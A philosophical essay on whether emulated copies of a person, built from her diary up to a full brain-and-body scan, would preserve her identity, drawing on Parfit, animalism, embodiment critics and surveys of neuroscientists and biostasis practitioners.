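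Whether a copy is her and how much it resembles her are separate questions, and some philosophers can say whether she survives without considering what the copy preserves. For an animalist, she was an organism, and nothing in a computer is that organism. McMahan requires the same regions of the brain to go on working, and Parfit's strict criterion requires enough of the same brain, so on their accounts she is dead too. Parfit would add that a good enough copy might give her most of what she had reason to want. What the copy preserves affects survival only if psychological continuity can run through some other reliable cause, such as a scan. The verdicts below assume that it can for every account except animalism, which rules this out.

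The engineers begin by training a language model on her diary, an example Zanichelli and colleagues also use to explain what a simulation is. The model would pick up her style and her opinions on the subjects she wrote about. If asked about a day in her childhood that she never mentioned, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. She filled gaps in her memories too, but with beliefs she had formed by living her life.

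The diary holds too little information. If she wrote 500 words a day for thirty years, it would contain about 33 million characters. At roughly one bit per character, the estimate for English used earlier for the fast typist, that is 33 million bits. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in the table above contains 523 million connections, so the diary could not record even one yes-or-no fact about each of them. Much of what is in her brain is common to everyone, and a model trained on other people's writing would already have some of that. But the diary would have to supply whatever was particular to her, and she left most of it out.

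Even a perfect diary might not preserve a person's self. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) is about AI agents, but its account of the self is general. It defines a self by memories, beliefs and goals, together with their role in guiding decisions. On this account, an agent that says it likes chocolate but never chooses it has only a description of that preference. Similarly, a model built from a woman's diary might write movingly about her brother but be no more willing than another model to put a task aside for his sake.

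On all four views, she has not survived as the diary model. The model has only a tiny fraction of the links that Parfit's strong connectedness requires. A defender of the extended self might count the diary as part of her if she used it as Otto used his notebook, but the model is not the diary. Even the diary's survival would not mean that she had survived, since a part of a person can outlast her, as a donated kidney can.

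### Why a record of conscious thoughts would not think

For their next attempt, the engineers copy everything she could consciously report and nothing else. In the best case, she reported every thought, image and feeling as she had it throughout her last year, and they have all the reports in order.

A copy made only from a record of her conscious thoughts ought to appeal to anyone who believes that a person is her consciousness, but it would not do anything. If it were started at the party, at the moment when she pictures the office door and feels sure that she knows the man's name, nothing in it would lead to the name. In her, a search that she could not observe produced the name, and the record contains the picture and the feeling but not the search. The same is true of nearly every other thought in the sequence, because she couldn't report how she found her words either. Like a transcript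 of a chess game, the record lists each step but can't produce the next one.

If the engineers replayed the record, it would only repeat last year's thoughts. They could train a model to predict each thought from the ones before it, but this would be a diary model with a more detailed diary, and it would do well on days like those in the record and badly on new ones. They could add a standard retrieval system modelled on an average brain, but it would not connect that office door with that name. To get her next thought rather than somebody else's, they would have to copy the connections that stored what she had learned, most of which was never conscious.

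Experiments on choice blindness suggest that the copy would have been worse if she had also tried to report the missing steps, by explaining each time why one thing reminded her of another. People can give confident reasons for choices they never made. If the engineers took her explanations for the actual causes of what she did, the copy would go on to act differently from her.

Consciousness quite possibly includes more than a person can report, since the typist may hear the rain without ever mentioning it. But this doesn't help someone who thinks that she is only the conscious part, because people don't seem to experience the search for a name at all. A better answer is that she needed the search, as she needed a heart, without being partly made of it. The argument about the copy does not refute this, but it does show that the two dependencies are very different. Her next thought would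 have been much the same with a stranger's heart, but not with a stranger's associations. Unconscious processing carried the links in her that make up Parfit's chains, so even if it was not part of her, she could not be psychologically continuous with something that had no equivalent of it.

On every view, a copy that only lists a person's past experiences fails to preserve the self. Dainton would have to agree, since he takes a self to be a system of capacities for experience, and such a list has no capacity for a new one. Yoshizawa and Kanai similarly conclude that the self is absent from an agent that keeps its memories but no longer uses them in its decisions.

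### From the cerebrum to the notebooks

The engineers now emulate her cerebrum. The emulation is a digital counterpart of the cerebrum that Parfit's surgeons kept alive in a vat. Unlike the record, this copy can continue thinking. It has her cortex and hippocampus, so it can try to recall names, and her friends would recognize its opinions and jokes. It lacks her cerebellum, which she needed to play the piano smoothly, and her hypothalamus, which helped to make her hungry.

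The missing brain stem may be the greatest loss. Its cells send noradrenaline and other neuromodulators throughout the cerebrum and help to keep it awake, and damage to the brain stem can put people in a coma. If the engineers put nothing in its place, the emulated cerebrum might be in something like a coma. If they supplied each chemical at a constant level, the copy might be awake but unable to become more alert in an emergency or to calm down afterwards.

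On the embodied part view, this copy preserves all of her, unless Merker is right that the brain stem is part of what makes up the conscious state. On the whole-mind view, she has lost some skills and drives. People survive strokes that take away more, so she has probably survived too, though diminished.

Next the engineers add the rest of her brain and connect it to a standard simulated body, with average glands and limbs of average length. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a generic body would be enough. In favour of copying her own body, they report that people's motor skills fit their own limbs, partly through adaptations in the spinal cord, and that hormones constantly affect temperament. On the other side, people lose limbs and organs without losing their memories, and an emulated brain might adapt as a living one does. They think experiments could eventually settle the question.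 That seems right about her piano playing and temperament, but an experiment could not tell us whether the result was her.

The woman would play clumsily at first, and she would no longer snap at people before lunch, because an average pancreas would release an average amount of insulin. By the earlier argument about variance, how much the rest of her character changed would depend on how closely her brain had adapted to her own glands, which nobody knows.

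Amputees give some idea of what it might be like to live in a body that doesn't fit. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) reports that 90 to 98% of them vividly feel the missing limb, and that in one study every user of an artificial limb found it unnatural at first. One called it "fitting a dead thing to your live body". The paper treats this as evidence that biological tissue matters. But the feeling of a limb that is gone also shows how much of the sense of having a body the brain can produce by itself. Some users also come to feel that the prosthesis is part of them. The copy might get used to its hands in the same way if its connections could change, but it never would with the fixed connections of today's larger models.

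For the fifth copy, the engineers scan her whole body and give the simulated body her proportions, spinal reflexes and glands. This copy plays as she did and is unpleasant to be around at half past one.

The historian Michael Bess thinks that even a scan this ambitious would miss her. Bess's *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* compares it to recording a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and claiming to have the symphony. A person exists over time, so he would want recordings of her brain over many years, and a machine that replicated the functions of a human body as well as a brain. The fifth copy is meant to meet the demand about the body. The symphony comparison is less convincing, because a millisecond of sound does not determine what the orchestra plays next, whereas the state of her brain and body at one moment may largely determine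 what she does next. A scan that captured that state would be more like having the players and the score.

An animalist might find this copy harder to dismiss because it includes a simulated heart, stomach and hormones. But a simulated stomach digests no food, and if the engineers grew a real body from her cells, it would be a new animal.

For the last copy, the engineers hand over her notebooks and put the copy back in touch with the people she knew. On the extended self thesis, every earlier copy lacked parts of her, while on the other views this step only gives her back her things. If the engineers hand over the original notebooks, the thesis also implies that these are the only parts of the copy that are numerically the same as parts of the original person. This is by far the easiest step, since anyone can copy text perfectly, and for a man like Otto it would matter more than well-tuned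 glands.

The engineers haven't copied the people she knows, however. If she and her brother rely on each other to remember their childhood, as the married couple did to remember the title of the musical, the copy can share in those memories only if he is willing to talk to it.

| Copy | How like her | Embodied part view | Whole-mind view | Animalism | Extended self thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
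| Model trained on her diary | In her writing, on subjects she wrote about | Not her | Not her | Not her | Not her |
| What she could consciously report | Matches thoughts she has already had | Not her | Not her | Not her | Not her |
| Cerebrum alone | Close in memory and opinions, poor in skills and moods | Her, if the cerebrum is enough for consciousness | Probably her, with parts missing | Not her | Probably her, with more parts missing |
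| Whole brain, standard body | Close, except in temper and movement | Her | Her, with some changes | Not her | Her, with parts missing |
| Whole brain, body tuned to hers | Very close | Her | Her | Not her | Her, with parts missing |
| The same, with notebooks and contacts | Very close, and as well informed as she was | Her | Her | Not her | Her, with nothing missing |

Each part copied after the cerebrum makes the copy more like the original person, but none changes any verdict on whether she survives. Someone deciding whether to pay extra to have her own glands copied would therefore not be deciding whether she would live, but how closely the copy would resemble her, which is reasonable to care about.

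### Objections from the body

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, rejects the assumption behind the table. Two people absorbed in the same novel, reading at the same pace, might have exactly similar minds for an hour, but they would still be two people. In the same way, a copy could think, feel and remember just as the original did and still be someone else. He argues that engineers can copy only information, and that a self is whoever has the information, not the information itself.

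This is a good objection to the view that likeness is enough for personal identity, but continuity theorists also require a causal link. Neither reader's thoughts come from the other's, while the copy's memories come from the woman's through the scan. The dispute is over whether that sort of causal link is enough, and the example of the two readers doesn't settle it.

Hauskeller also answers the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagined a man called Jack replacing himself piece by piece, starting with cochlear implants and ending with an electronic brain. Kurzweil argues that Jack is still Jack after each step, so he is still Jack at the end, and would be even if he had replaced everything at once. Hauskeller replies that water stays liquid as it cools degree by degree, and then it freezes. He is right that a series of small steps doesn't by itself prove that Jack survives. But the example gives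 no reason to think that there is a point at which a self is lost, or that replacing the brain is that point.

His remaining objection concerns the kind of life the copy would have. He argues that people love one another for things like how someone holds a knife or sips tea, so an upload would be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". That description fits the diary model and the emulated cerebrum, but it is much less fair to the copy with a body tuned to hers, which would hold a simulated knife exactly as she did.

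The same answer applies to Tyler Cowen's doubt about hormones from the gut and elsewhere. Even if those hormones affect more than passing states, his objection applies only to a copy without her glands, provided that simulated hormones do in a simulated brain what real ones did in hers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) extends this reply, arguing that if consciousness depends on a body and its surroundings, engineers should emulate those too. This answers any objection that some signal is missing, but it makes emulation much harder, since even models of flies still lack most of the chemistry.

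SelfAwarePatterns' *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017) discusses a report that Anil Seth had said in a talk that uploading is impossible because mind and body are so tightly bound together. Copying the body as well would answer that objection, but Seth has since argued that living matter may itself be special, and a simulated cell does not rebuild its own material, whatever its program calculates. If he is right, adding detail to the simulated body would not help, and none of the six copies would have any experiences.

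Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, thinks that the usual arguments about functionalism and machine consciousness miss the main difficulty. Believers in uploading reduce a mind to a formal pattern, yet expect to tell which mind it is. On embodied theories, a mind's identity depends on the details of what it is physically made of. That distinguishes one mind from another, but it creates a different problem, since the woman replaced much of the matter in her body during her life. Presumably an embodied theorist would say that one physical process continued throughout, which is close to what animalists and McMahan already say.

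The difficulty with patterns is clearest if the engineers run her file on two machines. Each copy has the same claim to be her, but they can't both be numerically identical to her, because then they would be identical to each other. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* counts two conscious processes. Yoshizawa and Kanai say that the copies start out as the same functional self, which they do not equate with numerical identity, and that each may have a welfare of its own. Parfit's criterion is met only if there is no rival, so by that criterion she is neither copy, although she would have been either one if the other machine had stayed off. Many people find it hard to believe that her survival could depend on what happens in another room. Parfit concluded that survival, in the strict sense, is not what she should have cared about. Among people who hope for revival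 by emulation, some believe that each copy immediately becomes a separate person and that deleting it would be killing, while others believe that deleting one might be acceptable as long as the memories remain.

### Whether her brother accepts it

Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that philosophers and engineers have both neglected the people around the copy. They consider personal identity to be in large part a social construct. On their view, the woman would continue only if the copy kept up her relationships and others went on believing that it was her. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognize each Dalai Lama as the reincarnation of his predecessor, and have in this way kept one identity going through a series of bodies without any scanning.

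Bamford and Danaher distinguish the question other people would ask about the copy from the question the woman being copied would ask. Other people want to know whether the copy should have her roles, rights and duties, such as owning her flat and owing her debts. It is plausible that people settle this among themselves, much as they settle who counts as married. She herself wants to know whether she will wake up. Bamford and Danaher hold that social factors matter here too, but they disagree about how much. One thinks that there is no truth about a person's identity beyond what people, including that person, believe about it. The other thinks that this may leave something out, and that someone who had lived entirely alone would still have a limited kind of identity.

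The stronger version has odd consequences. If the engineers told her family that the diary model was an emulation of her brain, and they believed it, she would have survived until they learned otherwise. She might also have survived according to her brother but not according to her colleagues. People judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character, so a family might accept a kind but invented version of her more readily than an accurate copy whose standard hormones had made it curt. Recognition seems a sensible way to decide who gets the flat, but it is a poor guide to whether she woke up.

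### What neuroscientists and practitioners expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% of those who answered the question agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But the median respondent gave only a 40% chance that a preserved brain, combined with general knowledge of how human neurons behave, would in theory be enough to make an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The estimate rose to 62% if there were also recordings from that person's own brain cells, made while she was alive. This gives some support to Bess's view that a single scan is not enough.

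Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a preserved brain would hold enough to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but few respondents gave an answer close to that, because most answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median respondent expected an emulation of a worm by about 2045, of a mouse by about 2065 and of a human by about 2125. Fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists who received the survey replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

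These neuroscientists were estimating how closely an emulation could match the original, not whether the person would survive. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller survey that did ask about survival. Its 22 respondents all worked, or had worked, in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Asked about an optimal emulation of themselves, 73% at least leaned towards calling it a genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such people are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. In a survey of cryonicists that they cite, about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In a survey of philosophers about Parfit's Teletransporter, which builds a complete living body, 40.1% thought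 that the traveller dies and 35.2% that he survives.

One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would share that enthusiasm, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. If so, asking the copy would not reveal whether the original person had survived.

The practitioners' answers don't cover partial copies, because they were asked to imagine a full emulation, "not just a partial brain simulation". McKenzie and colleagues also asked how much of the body a revival would need to repair or replace, but respondents who had emulation in mind couldn't tell how the question applied to them, and the answers were of no use.
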